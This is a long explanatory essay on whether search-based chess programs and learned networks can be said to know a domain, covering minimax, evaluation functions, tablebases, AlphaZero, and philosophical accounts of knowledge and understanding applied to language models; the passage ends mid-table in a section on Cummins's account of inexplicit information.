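# What it means for a learned model to know a domain: learned predictors and search-based systems

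## How do search-based and learned game systems choose a move?

A chess program takes a position and returns a legal move. Since the 1950s, most programs have done this by search, which means generating possible continuations and comparing where they lead. More recently, it has become practical to use a learned predictor, a trained neural network that maps a position directly to a move, or to an estimate of who is winning, without trying out lines of play.

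Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether search programs or learned predictors know chess or any other domain (a bounded subject with its own facts and skills). A search program may be strong only because it calculates fast, and a predictor may only be good at reproducing patterns from its training data. Chess is convenient for this debate because its rules are exact, people have studied it for centuries, and computers have proved the right answer for positions with few pieces.

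### One position with two results

In one of those small positions, White has a king on e5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has only a king, on e7. (The letters a to h name the columns, and numbers name the rows, counted from White's side.) White wins by moving the pawn to the eighth row, where it becomes a queen.

With the pieces on the same squares, White can force a win if it is Black's turn, but Black can hold a draw if it is White's. The two kings face each other with one empty square between them, and since kings may never stand next to each other, whichever side has to move must give way. If Black has to move, the black king steps aside and lets the white king through. If White has to move, Black answers each step by facing the white king again.

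### The game tree and minimax

Each legal move in a position leads to a new position, each reply leads to another, and so on until the game ends. These positions form a tree with the current position at its root. A ply is one move by one side, so a move and its reply go two plies deep.

Minimax is the rule for getting a decision out of such a tree. Marsland and Björnsson (1997), in *From MiniMax to Manhattan*, a short history of computer chess, credit the proposal to von Neumann and Morgenstern. The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, then set out how a computer could carry it out. Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and every resulting position has a score, with higher numbers better for White:

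| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| B | +9 | −7 | +2 | −7 |
| C | 0 | −6 | +3 | −6 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each White move counts as the minimum of its row. White plays A, the move with the largest minimum. The +9 in row B is the highest score in the table, but it doesn't affect the decision because Black would never allow it. (The three minima come from Shannon's diagram; the nine scores are illustrations that fit them.) In symbols, White picks the move *i* that gives max over *i* of min over *j* of *f*(*i*, *j*), where *j* runs over Black's replies and *f* is the score. For deeper trees, the program works from the last ply back to the root, taking the maximum at White's turns and the minimum at Black's.

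Minimax would play perfect chess if it could search every line to the end of the game, but Shannon calculated that this is infeasible. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move and its reply give about a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10^120. A machine checking one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Programmers have since found ways to skip lines that cannot affect the result, most importantly alpha-beta pruning, but the whole tree is still too large to search.

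### The evaluation function

A real program therefore stops early and estimates. The estimate comes from its evaluation function, the part that scores a position without looking further ahead. Shannon's example is a weighted sum. For each item in the table below, the program subtracts Black's count from White's, multiplies the difference by the weight, and adds up the results:

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
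| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Weakness in a pawn's placing (doubled, backward or isolated) | −0.5 |
| Legal move available | 0.1 |

In Shannon's weighted sum, the king's weight is larger than everything else combined, so that the sum accounts for checkmate. The other weights express traditional chess knowledge as numbers, with a queen worth about nine pawns and a rook about five. Shannon called his last two weights rough estimates and thought any such principle probably has counterexamples.

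Sixty-odd years later, the method had more components but the same basic structure. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the evaluation in the 2016 version of Stockfish, a free and very strong chess program, as a weighted sum of handcrafted features, including king safety, pawn structure and trapped pieces.

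In the king-and-pawn ending, counting material alone gives White +1, whoever is to move. Shannon's full formula does no better, because no term in it depends on whose turn it is. It subtracts 0.5 because the pawn is isolated and 0.1 because White has four legal moves to Black's five, leaving +0.4 whichever side is to move.

The formula also gives misleading scores in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, White is nine points ahead for only one ply. Shannon proposed applying the formula only in quiet positions, and later programs play out pending captures before scoring a position.

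### Searching the ending

A program that counts only material can still get the ending right if it searches deep enough. Play may go 1...Kd7 2.Kf6 Ke8 3.e5 Kf8 4.e6 Ke8 5.e7 Kd7 6.Kf7 Kd6 7.e8=Q. (K marks a king move, a bare square marks a pawn move, and the three dots show that Black starts.) The count stays at +1 for eleven plies, then rises to +9 when the pawn becomes a queen on the twelfth. Black has no defence that delays the queen further, and if White promoted a move earlier, Black's king would capture it.

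With White to move, the score never jumps if Black defends well. One try is 1.Kd5 Kd7 2.e5 Ke7 3.e6 Ke8 4.Kd6 Kd8 5.e7+ Ke8. White must now either abandon the pawn or play 6.Ke6, which draws by stalemate because Black has no legal move and is not in check. White can avoid stalemate by moving the king back and forth and keeping the pawn, so a twelve-ply search that counts material still returns +1. The search distinguishes the two cases but does not prove that the second is a draw.

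Searching twelve plies ahead takes a lot of work even with only three pieces on the board. With about five legal moves at each ply, there are some 240 million lines, though most of them pass through the same positions.

### Knowledge in place of search

A person who has learned the ending does almost none of this. A side has the opposition when the kings face each other with one square between them and the other side must move. Textbooks give the rule that, except with pawns on the edge of the board, White wins if at least two of these conditions hold: the white king is in front of its pawn, White has the opposition, the white king has reached the sixth row. White meets the first two conditions when Black is to move, but only the first when White is to move. Black can then keep White from meeting another by taking the opposition at every step.

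Half the rule would already save most of the search. When the pawn is on e4, the squares d6, e6 and f6 are its key squares: once the white king stands on one of them, White can force the pawn through. With Black to move, every legal king move lets White reach a key square at once. So the depth that a program needs depends on what its evaluation function contains:

| What the evaluation contains | Plies of search needed to find the win |
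|---|---|
| Material only | 12 |
| Material and the key squares | 2 |
| The two-out-of-three rule | 0 |

A tablebase does without both the rule and the search. It is a complete table of correct results for all positions with few pieces. Shannon considered a "dictionary" of this sort for the whole of chess and dismissed it, because it would need roughly 10^43 entries. For king and pawn against king the dictionary is small. The source code of Stockfish 14, from 2021, builds one with 196,608 entries, which is two sides to move, times 24 pawn squares, times 64 squares for each king. (Mirroring the board takes care of the other 24 pawn squares.)

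The program first marks the positions whose result is obvious. A position is a win for White if the pawn can promote safely, and a draw if Black is in stalemate or can take the pawn. The program then sweeps repeatedly through the remaining positions. A position with White to move becomes a win if any move leads to a win, and a draw if every move leads to a draw. A position with Black to move becomes a draw if any move leads to a draw, and a win for White if every move leads to a win for White. After fifteen sweeps, no more positions change.

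Endgame tables are built by a procedure that the Chessprogramming wiki's *Endgame Tablebases* calls retrograde analysis. It runs minimax backwards from the end of the game, so the table holds the outcome of a search that has already been completed. Marsland and Björnsson report that the programs of 1997 had such tables for endings with five or fewer pieces and played those endings without searching. The tables now cover endings with up to seven pieces.

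The Chessprogramming wiki notes that a table marking positions only as wins or draws also needs some measure of distance, or White may move forever among winning positions without actually winning. It also cites a set of rules, published by Max Bramer in 1977, that correctly decides every position in this ending. The table and the rules give the same answers, but the table takes about 12 kilobytes for each side to move and doesn't require the programmer to understand the opposition, while the rules require a chess player's analysis.

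Knowledge and search can therefore substitute for each other to some extent. The opposition rule takes almost no computation to apply, but it covers only one ending and has exceptions. Search by material can be used in any chess position, but it is always slow. In a few games, knowledge removes almost all need for search. Shannon's example is Nim, in which two players take matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one above the other, the player to move is in a losing position when every column contains an even number of ones. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move is losing. A machine with this formula needs to look only one ply ahead to play perfectly. Nobody has such a formula for chess, and Shannon doubted that one would ever be found.

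### Policy networks and value networks

A learned predictor is another way to avoid the search, without anyone writing the rule down. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers (the type of network used in today's language models) on chess positions that Stockfish had scored. They compared three things a network might learn to output.

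In the first version, the network receives a position and one legal move, and estimates the chance of winning after that move. The program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate. In the ending above, White has five legal moves after 1...Kd7, so the program runs the network five times. In the second version, the network receives only a position and estimates the chance of winning from there. The program applies it to the position after each legal move and picks the one that is worst for the opponent. In the third version, the network gives every move a probability, and the program plays the most likely legal one. Ruoss and colleagues say that none of these uses explicit search. The second version does generate positions one ply ahead, which makes the distinction slightly less clear, but it doesn't explore any line of play.

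Such a network receives the two versions of the ending as strings of text that differ only in the letter for the side to move. Whether its output changes as it should depends entirely on the weights it learned in training. We can't check this by reading a line of code, as we could with a tablebase or a handwritten rule.

A policy network outputs move probabilities, and a value network outputs the expected result. One network can produce both, as in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues introduced in 2017. Silver and colleagues write this as (**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*), where *s* is a position, **p** is a list of move probabilities, and *v* is a number between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. In the king-and-pawn ending, the correct value for White is +1 if Black is to move and 0 if White is.

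### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero chooses its moves using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), guided by that network. MCTS grows a tree of continuations selectively, whereas plain minimax examines every continuation to a fixed depth.

The search consists of many short simulations, each of which starts at the current position and moves down the tree. At every step, a simulation favours moves that have a high probability from the policy network, a high average value so far, and few visits. Favouring moves with few visits keeps the search from concentrating on one promising move before it has tried the others. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the value network scores it, and the program includes that score in the averages of all the moves that led there. At the end, the program chooses a move according to how often the simulations visited it. If the policy network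 gives 2.Kf6 a high probability after 1...Kd7, most of the early simulations follow that move, and White's other four king moves get a few visits each in case the network is wrong.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the policy controls the breadth of the search tree and the value function controls its depth, because a run can stop at a scored position instead of continuing to the end of the game. Shannon's "type B" program was to have functions for both purposes, one to decide whether a move is worth exploring and another to decide when a position is quiet enough to stop. He proposed to write these by hand, with high marks for checks and captures.

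AlphaZero's network gets its skill from the search that it steers. The program plays against itself, starting with random weights, and after each batch of games training adjusts the network to reduce the loss that Silver and colleagues give as

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a gap between the predicted value *v* and the game's result *z*. The second penalises a difference between the network's move probabilities **p** and the search's distribution over moves **π**. The third keeps the weights θ small. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that this loop makes progress because the self-play games involve search, which makes them slightly better than the games the network has learned from so far. As the network learns to match them, its weights come to encode what the search calculated during play. The next search then starts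 from a better network, and the games improve again.

### Elo ratings

To compare such systems researchers use the Elo scale, on which the difference between two ratings predicts the score of a match. With one point for a win and half a point for a draw,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

where the difference is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equal players expect 0.5 points per game. A lead of 200 gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

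The formula can also convert results into rating differences. AlphaZero's 2017 match against Stockfish ended with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, which is 64 points out of 100, and a score of 0.64 corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points. Silver and colleagues remark that frequent draws at the top level compress the rating scale in chess, so the lead may look small for a player that never lost. Ratings also mean little outside the group of players that produced them. Ruoss and colleagues warn that ratings from their own tournament are not directly comparable with those from the public chess site Lichess.

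### Engines that combine the two

Almost all leading engines combine search and learning. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of recent chess research, traces the division of move choice into search and evaluation back to Shannon and notes that AlphaZero kept its explicit search while learning most of the rest. Leela Chess Zero, which builds on AlphaZero, also pairs Monte Carlo tree search with a trained network.

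Stockfish also combines search with learning, but it started from the search side. For years it was the standard example of fast search with handwritten chess knowledge. Its developers removed the last of the handwritten evaluation in Stockfish 16.1, in 2024, and a neural network now scores every position. The program still searches extensively. Stockfish 18, from 2026, can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, and its developers list a new evaluation network and a heavily refined search among the improvements. One refinement uses patterns found during the search to correct the network's scores as the program plays. For Stockfish 19, later the same year, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions rescored by a Leela network. They report a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18, or an expected score of about 0.56 against it.

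"Learned" and "search-based" more often describe parts of an engine than whole engines, and researchers can test those parts separately. Ruoss and colleagues tested Leela with its policy network alone, with its value network alone, and with 400 simulations of tree search. A claim about what Leela knows about chess therefore has to specify which of these three versions it refers to.

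## What must be true of a system before we say it knows a domain?

A claim that Leela or any other program knows chess also has to specify the kind of knowledge. A person can know that something is so, for example that White wins the king-and-pawn ending if Black is to move. A person can also know how to do something, such as win that ending, or understand a subject, which here would include seeing why having to move hurts Black. People often have one of these kinds of knowledge without another. A spectator can memorise the result but still fail to win the position, and a strong player can win it in seconds without being able to explain the technique.

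### Knowing how

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting a fact about what to do and then acting on it. Consulting a fact is itself something people do well or badly, so if doing anything well required a consultation, each consultation would require another, without end. In one of Ryle's examples, a boy learning chess knows how to play if he makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent makes one. He doesn't need to be able to state the rules, and being able to recite them isn't enough.

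Ryle thought know-how required more than flawless performance. A well-regulated clock keeps good time, but he denied that this makes it intelligent. A person with know-how also notices lapses, corrects them and adjusts to new circumstances. These abilities show in what the person does over many occasions, so Ryle saw no need to look for a hidden stock of facts behind them.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in "Knowing How" (2001) that know-how is a kind of knowledge-that. In their view, to know how to win the ending is to know, of a particular way of playing, that it is a way to win. They point out that English treats "knows how to" like "knows where to" and "knows when to", which nobody thinks describe special abilities. They also reject Ryle's regress argument, because people often use facts without consulting them first, as when they turn a knob to open a door. Know-how can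 also outlast ability, since a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play.

One difficulty for this view is that a beginner can watch a grandmaster win the ending and correctly think "that is a way to win it" without knowing how to do it. Stanley and Williamson answer that the beginner lacks a "practical mode of presentation" of the technique. Critics object that nobody can explain this mode without mentioning the ability to win, which brings the account back to Ryle's view that knowing how is an ability.

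The dispute affects what we can conclude from a chess program's strong play. If Ryle is right, a wide enough range of good play, including recovery from trouble, settles whether the program knows how to play. Stanley and Williamson would also require the program to be in a state that counts as knowing a fact.

### Knowing that

The traditional definition says that a person knows something if it is true, the person believes it, and the person has a justification for believing it. The last condition excludes lucky guesses. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in which all three conditions hold but the person still doesn't know. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar case. John sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that a sheep is there. The animal is a dog, but a real sheep is standing out of sight in the field. John's belief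 is true and justified, but he is right by luck.

The same can happen in chess. Suppose a student reads in a trusted textbook that White wins the position in the diagram. The printer has inserted the wrong diagram, but by coincidence White wins that position too.

Reliabilists hold that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't give reasons for it. This suits a trained network, which has a measurable error rate and usually can't give reasons. But any single output can be classed under many processes with different error rates, which is known as the generality problem. For example, the same output may be an evaluation of a chess position, of an ending, and of an ending unlike any in the training data. The network could be excellent at evaluating chess positions in general and poor at evaluating unfamiliar endings, and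 reliabilism alone doesn't settle which error rate to use.

Other philosophers, including Williamson and Duncan Pritchard, require that a belief be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. Alvin Goldman's barn example shows why. A driver looks at the only real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts. He has good eyesight and correctly believes he is looking at a barn, but he would have believed the same about any of the fakes.

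Safety needs an adjustment for chess. The rules fix the result of every position, so a true belief that White wins a certain ending could not have been false. Defenders of safety therefore also ask whether the same method could easily have given a false belief about a similar question. For example, a network might evaluate a king-and-pawn ending as a win regardless of whose turn it is. If the ending is a win only when Black is to move, the network is right in that case, but its belief is unsafe because the same method gives the wrong answer when White is to move.

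On virtue accounts, whether a true belief is knowledge depends on why it is true. Ernest Sosa holds that a belief is knowledge when it is true because of the believer's competence, as a good shot hits because of the archer's skill. A skilful shot may instead hit only because one gust blew the arrow off course and another blew it back. Linda Zagzebski also requires the belief to come from an aim at the truth, because she takes intellectual virtues to be traits of people who have that aim. A network could meet Sosa's requirement if it gets the ending right by computing who has the opposition, but it is much less clear what would count as meeting Zagzebski's.

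### Five definitions for language models

Large language models are networks trained to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. Researchers often credit such a model with a fact if it can complete a sentence like "The capital of Germany is __", even though it may complete a paraphrase with another city. Fierro and colleagues wanted a stricter standard, so they turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions for these models. They also asked philosophers and computer scientists to rate each definition from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" means 1 or 2.

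| Definition | A model knows *p* if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | *p* is true, and the model believes *p*, everything *p* implies, and nothing that contradicts *p* | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | *p* is true, the model believes *p*, and there is a rationale for *p* that people can at least partly interpret | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
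| Knowledge as basic | the model's "knowledge bank" includes *p* | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Virtue | *p* is true, and the model believes *p* only because of truthfulness | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Prediction | the model probably has true beliefs about *p* and its relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

"Believes" here means that the model gives *p* high confidence compared with the alternatives.

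The true-belief definition follows Crispin Sartwell, who argued that knowledge needs no justification as long as beliefs form a coherent system. As formalised, it is far too strict. The rules of chess imply whether the starting position is a win or a draw with best play, but nobody knows which, so under this definition nobody believes the rules of chess. The prediction definition avoids this problem by including only relevant consequences and requiring only probable belief.

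Fierro and colleagues tested the definitions on one fact, that platypuses are mammals, and one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. These answers contradict each other, so the model fails the true-belief definition. When asked for a step-by-step explanation, it listed fur and milk and treated egg-laying as an exception, which they accept as a justification. It also passes the prediction definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true in most cases. In philosophy, anyone with a justified true belief also has a true belief, but here the model meets the justification definition and fails the true-belief definition because only the latter requires coherence.

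The survey had 105 respondents, about 53 of them philosophers and 38 computer scientists, recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts. They rated statements about an imaginary discovery that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. With so few volunteers, differences of a few points mean little, and the wording may have affected some ratings. The statement for true belief left out the coherence requirement, and Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" made people less willing to accept the prediction definition. The definition of knowledge as basic is meant to represent Williamson's view, but it doesn't require *p* to be true. Williamson holds that people can know only truths, so he would presumably have disagreed with it too.

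Still, both groups preferred the two definitions that require a correct answer to have either a justification or the right kind of cause. Most philosophers rejected the prediction definition, which Fierro and colleagues consider closest to how researchers test language models.

Few respondents thought that only humans can know things (22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists). When asked whether the language models of the time had knowledge, 54% of philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. More respondents thought such models could have knowledge in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists).

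### Finding a belief inside a network

Most of these definitions require belief, and it is hard to establish what a network believes. Decision theorists infer a person's beliefs from choices. For example, someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows thinks rain is more likely. Language models can't collect winnings, so Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking at a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. A common tool is a probe, a small separate model trained to predict a chosen property from those activations, in this case whether a sentence is true.

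Herrmann and Levinstein concede that many theories of belief don't require internal representations. They examine the internals of language models because behavioural evidence is limited and internal access is complete. The first reason is weaker for chess networks, since anyone can collect a network's moves in millions of positions. But two networks can choose the same moves by different methods, and internal evidence helps to tell the methods apart. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that behaviour can also help, because patterns of failure in unusual cases can point to a specific method.

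Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** means that the beliefs read from the model should mostly be true on questions it ought to get right, since otherwise they would not help explain its success. But accuracy on one set of sentences can mislead. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that scored over 80% on common facts stated without negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on negated sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned to detect something that matched truth only in the original sentences.

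**Coherence** requires the model's beliefs to fit together across negations, combinations and paraphrases. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model can't give high confidence to both "even" and "odd". This standard is limited because other properties, such as being widely believed, can be about as coherent as truth.

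In *Epistemology of Language Models*, Kim and Thorne (2024) found that language models behaved incoherently when given observations that conflict with general facts, such as a young amphibian living on land. Models that had to choose an explanation mostly protected the general fact and blamed special circumstances, but many gave up the general fact when they had to choose which statement to revise. The largest Flan-T5 model protected the general fact in 83% of cases in the first task and 7% in the second. Part of the drop may come from the wording, because the second task phrased the alternative as a denial that special circumstances existed.

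**Uniformity** requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across subjects. If a probe works for cities but not for numbers, researchers can't rely on it where they don't already know the answers. Marks and Tegmark found that positive and negative statements about cities could need different probes, which is some evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this standard as partly practical and expect better tools to make it easier to meet.

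**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. Researchers test this by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers change its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the advice should get worse. Use is hard to test for beliefs in general because the right output depends on the model's task. It is easier to test in a chess network, whose task is fixed.

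A probe can recover information from a model even if the model doesn't use it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. An observer with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information.

### Understanding a subject

Philosophers of understanding usually emphasise that someone who understands a subject sees how its parts depend on each other and can handle new cases. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) divide understanding into three tiers and say what each would require inside a network.

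Conceptual understanding requires a feature, an internal pattern that unites different appearances of the same thing. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It activated for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, which showed that the feature affects the output.

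State-of-the-world understanding requires links between features, such as one from the bridge to San Francisco. Much of this information is in the weights of layers that process one word at a time. A more demanding version requires the network to update its picture as things change. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a network trained on moves in the board game Othello.

Principled understanding requires a circuit, a part of the network that replaces separate stored cases with a general procedure. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. Sums wrap round at 113 as hours do at 12, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network soon got all its training examples right but did poorly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

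By then, the network was adding angles. It represented a number *a* as the angle 2π*ka*/113 on a circle, for five different values of *k*, and combined two numbers using the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

It then scored each possible answer *c* by, in effect, adding up

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

over the five values of *k*. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. With *k* = 1 alone, the wrong answers 12 and 14 would score almost as high as 13. Higher values of *k* give sharper peaks but also peaks in other places, and only the right answer does well on all five.

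Nanda and colleagues disabled this circuit and, separately, the rest of the network at various points in training. They found that the circuit formed gradually while the network was still relying on memorised sums. A training penalty on large weights later removed the memorised sums.

Beckmann and Queloz count this as principled understanding, because one procedure now covers all the cases. But a pocket calculator also contains a compact circuit that adds correctly, and few people would say it understands arithmetic. Unlike the calculator, the network discovered its procedure in training, but that matters only if understanding depends partly on how a system got its procedure. Beckmann and Queloz also accept that circuits and shallow shortcuts coexist in the same model, so a model may understand one task and not another.

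### Six conditions

These accounts suggest six conditions for saying that a system knows a domain. The list is a provisional tool for comparing systems, and no single theory includes all six conditions.

| Condition | Required by | Not required by |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability on new cases | Reliabilists; Herrmann and Levinstein, as accuracy | Sartwell, who needs only a true belief in a coherent system |
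| Representation | Herrmann and Levinstein; Beckmann and Queloz | Ryle; decision theorists who infer belief from choices |
| Causal use | Herrmann and Levinstein; Sosa, in so far as success must come from competence | Ryle, who looks for no inner cause |
| Robustness in nearby cases | Defenders of safety | Sosa, who allows that a real skill might easily have failed |
| Transfer to other tasks | Theories of understanding | Reliabilists, when the question is about a single fact |
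| Access to reasons | The traditional definition, if justification means having reasons | Reliabilists; Ryle |

The opposition rule shows how to test each condition. To test reliability, researchers could train the network without any positions that have the pawn on the c column or its mirror image, the f column, then check its answers on those positions against the table of king-and-pawn endings. The test positions must be kept out of training because, as Millière and Buckner point out, leaked test questions can make a model look better than it is. The researchers should also report separately on positions where having to move is a disadvantage. Because these are rare, a network could score well overall without learning the opposition.

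To test for representation, researchers could train a probe on the activations to predict whether White has the opposition. The examples must include positions where Black is to move but the kings don't face each other, and positions where the kings face each other but White is to move. Otherwise the probe might succeed by detecting only whose turn it is.

Testing whether a network causally uses a representation requires an intervention. With the white king on e5, the pawn on e4, the black king on e7 and Black to move, White has the opposition and wins. If researchers change the representation so that it no longer encodes White as having the opposition, the network's evaluation should drop towards a draw. They should then make the same change with the white king on e6, the pawn on e5 and the black king on e8. White wins that position whoever is to move, so the evaluation should stay high.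 If it drops there too, the researchers may have changed something broader, such as a general estimate of White's chances.

To test robustness, researchers can make small changes to the first position. If all three pieces move one column to the left, onto the d column, White still wins only if Black is to move. Moving them one row up instead gives the second position, which White wins whichever side is to move. Moving them to the a column makes the position a draw whichever side is to move, because the pawn is now on the edge. A network with a robust grasp of the ending should change its evaluation exactly when the result in the table changes.

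Transfer means using the same knowledge for another task. A network that evaluates the ending correctly might still choose the wrong king move, or win as White but fail to hold the draw as Black. A harder test is a position with a pair of rooks still on the board, where trading them would lead to this ending. To decide whether to trade, a player needs to know who will have the opposition afterwards. The system has to be able to attempt the tasks, since a network that outputs only moves can't answer questions in English.

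Access to reasons means that the system can give the grounds for its answer, for example that Black has to step aside and the white king then reaches a key square. A tablebase entry contains only the result. A search program can show a winning line, but the line contains no reference to the opposition. A language model can write out the textbook rule, though it may have reached its answer some other way. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work showing that people can easily produce justifications for a model's decisions that don't match how the model works. One check is to change a fact the explanation relies on. If the model's explanation is that White wins because Black must move, and researchers then give White the move, both the answer and the explanation should change.

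## Can a program that only follows rules know anything about chess?

Programmers often say what a program knows without applying anything like the six conditions. If a chess program lets a winning game slip into a draw because the same position has come up three times, its programmer may say that the program doesn't know about repetition. The programmer is explaining the mistake and predicting that the program will make it again, without having searched the program for a missing sentence about repetition.

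Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such remarks are literally true. Newspapers covered their argument in 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

### Newell's knowledge level

The repetition example comes from Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, who took such remarks literally. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) begins with the several levels at which engineers describe the same computer. They describe voltages at the circuit level, bits at the logic level, and data structures and the procedures that process them at the symbol level. Newell proposed another level above these, at which a system has only goals, possible actions and knowledge. Behaviour at this level follows one law, the principle of rationality. If an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell defined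 knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from this principle.

By this definition, a program that avoids repetition when it is winning and seeks it when it is losing knows about repetition, however it manages this. Newell also denied that any stored structure could be the knowledge itself. In his chess example, an observer could ask whether the queen can take the pawn now, whether it could next move, or whether it could if the bishop moved or the rook disappeared. The observer can't say in advance where the list of relevant facts ends, so a table pairing every goal and situation with the right action would have to be infinite. A system must produce such facts when it needs them, by running procedures on stored data. Newell's slogan was that a representation equals knowledge plus access, and access requires computation.

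The king-and-pawn ending illustrates the slogan. Bramer's rules, the finished table, and a search that follows every line to its end all give the same result for every position. They are equivalent at the knowledge level and differ only in the resources needed to access that knowledge.

But on Newell's account, an agent knows everything that follows from what it has stored, so a program that contains the rules of chess and the goal of winning would already know the best move in every position. A beginner's program would differ from a champion only in its access to that knowledge. Newell accepted such awkward consequences and called the knowledge level a radically incomplete approximation. It works well for predicting that people can find the bedroom in their own house, but badly for predicting what they will deduce from a new set of axioms, a task much more like chess.

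Newell also left out two things that matter to philosophers. He didn't require knowledge to be true, and remarked that by philosophers' standards AI deals only in beliefs. He assumed that a system's knowledge is about something outside it, and left the explanation to the lower levels.

### The program that brought its queen out early

Newell thought the philosopher Daniel Dennett was trying to describe the same class of systems. Someone who takes what Dennett calls the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals and expecting it to act sensibly on them. Newell read Dennett's stances as belonging to the observer, but he believed the knowledge level exists whether or not anybody describes a system that way.

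Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Getting the queen out early is usually a mistake, because the opponent can develop other pieces while attacking the queen and forcing it to move again. The remark was useful, since opponents could usually count on chasing the rival program's queen around the board. But Dennett reported that nothing in the rival program meant "I should get my queen out early".

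Cummins (1986) started from this story in *Inexplicit Information*. He agreed that people often describe systems this way and that it helps them. He wanted to know what inside a system makes the description correct, and he worked through several ways a program he called CHESS could have acquired the habit.

In the simplest case, CHESS does represent the goal, although its programmer never wrote it down. Suppose the program contains a general instruction to bring out the highest-rated piece in a certain circumstance. If that circumstance usually arises early, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, CHESS will construct the goal "deploy the queen" during play. Cummins found this case boring. He argued that we should look for representations in the running system rather than in the program's text, and he was interested in systems that never construct such a goal.

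The information may be implicit in the order in which the program does things. Cummins called this control-implicit information. For example, a program for finding faults in electrical circuits might check the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is working, even if no memory cell records this. Similarly, CHESS might consider its lowest-rated pieces first and turn to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move with the others. The programmer meant this order to keep the queen at home. But the routine that scores moves was designed mainly for later stages of the game and rewards aggression, and few opening moves are aggressive. CHESS therefore keeps rejecting moves by the other pieces and turns to the queen much too early. In doing so, it in effect assumes that no other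 move is aggressive enough.

The information may also lie partly in the surroundings. Cummins called such information domain-implicit. His example is a set of directions to his house: two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon. The directions lead to the house but don't contain its address, and nobody could work out the address without following them, either on the ground or on a detailed map. CHESS might likewise have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents respond to these tactics in similar ways, until CHESS can protect its knights only by moving its queen. Cummins thought that in this case neither CHESS nor its programmer thinks the queen should come out early, and that if anyone has that goal, it is the opponent.

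Finally, CHESS might simply contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins proposed no experiments, but a researcher could tell the four cases apart by changing one thing at a time:

| Source of the habit | Change that should keep the queen at home |
|---|---|
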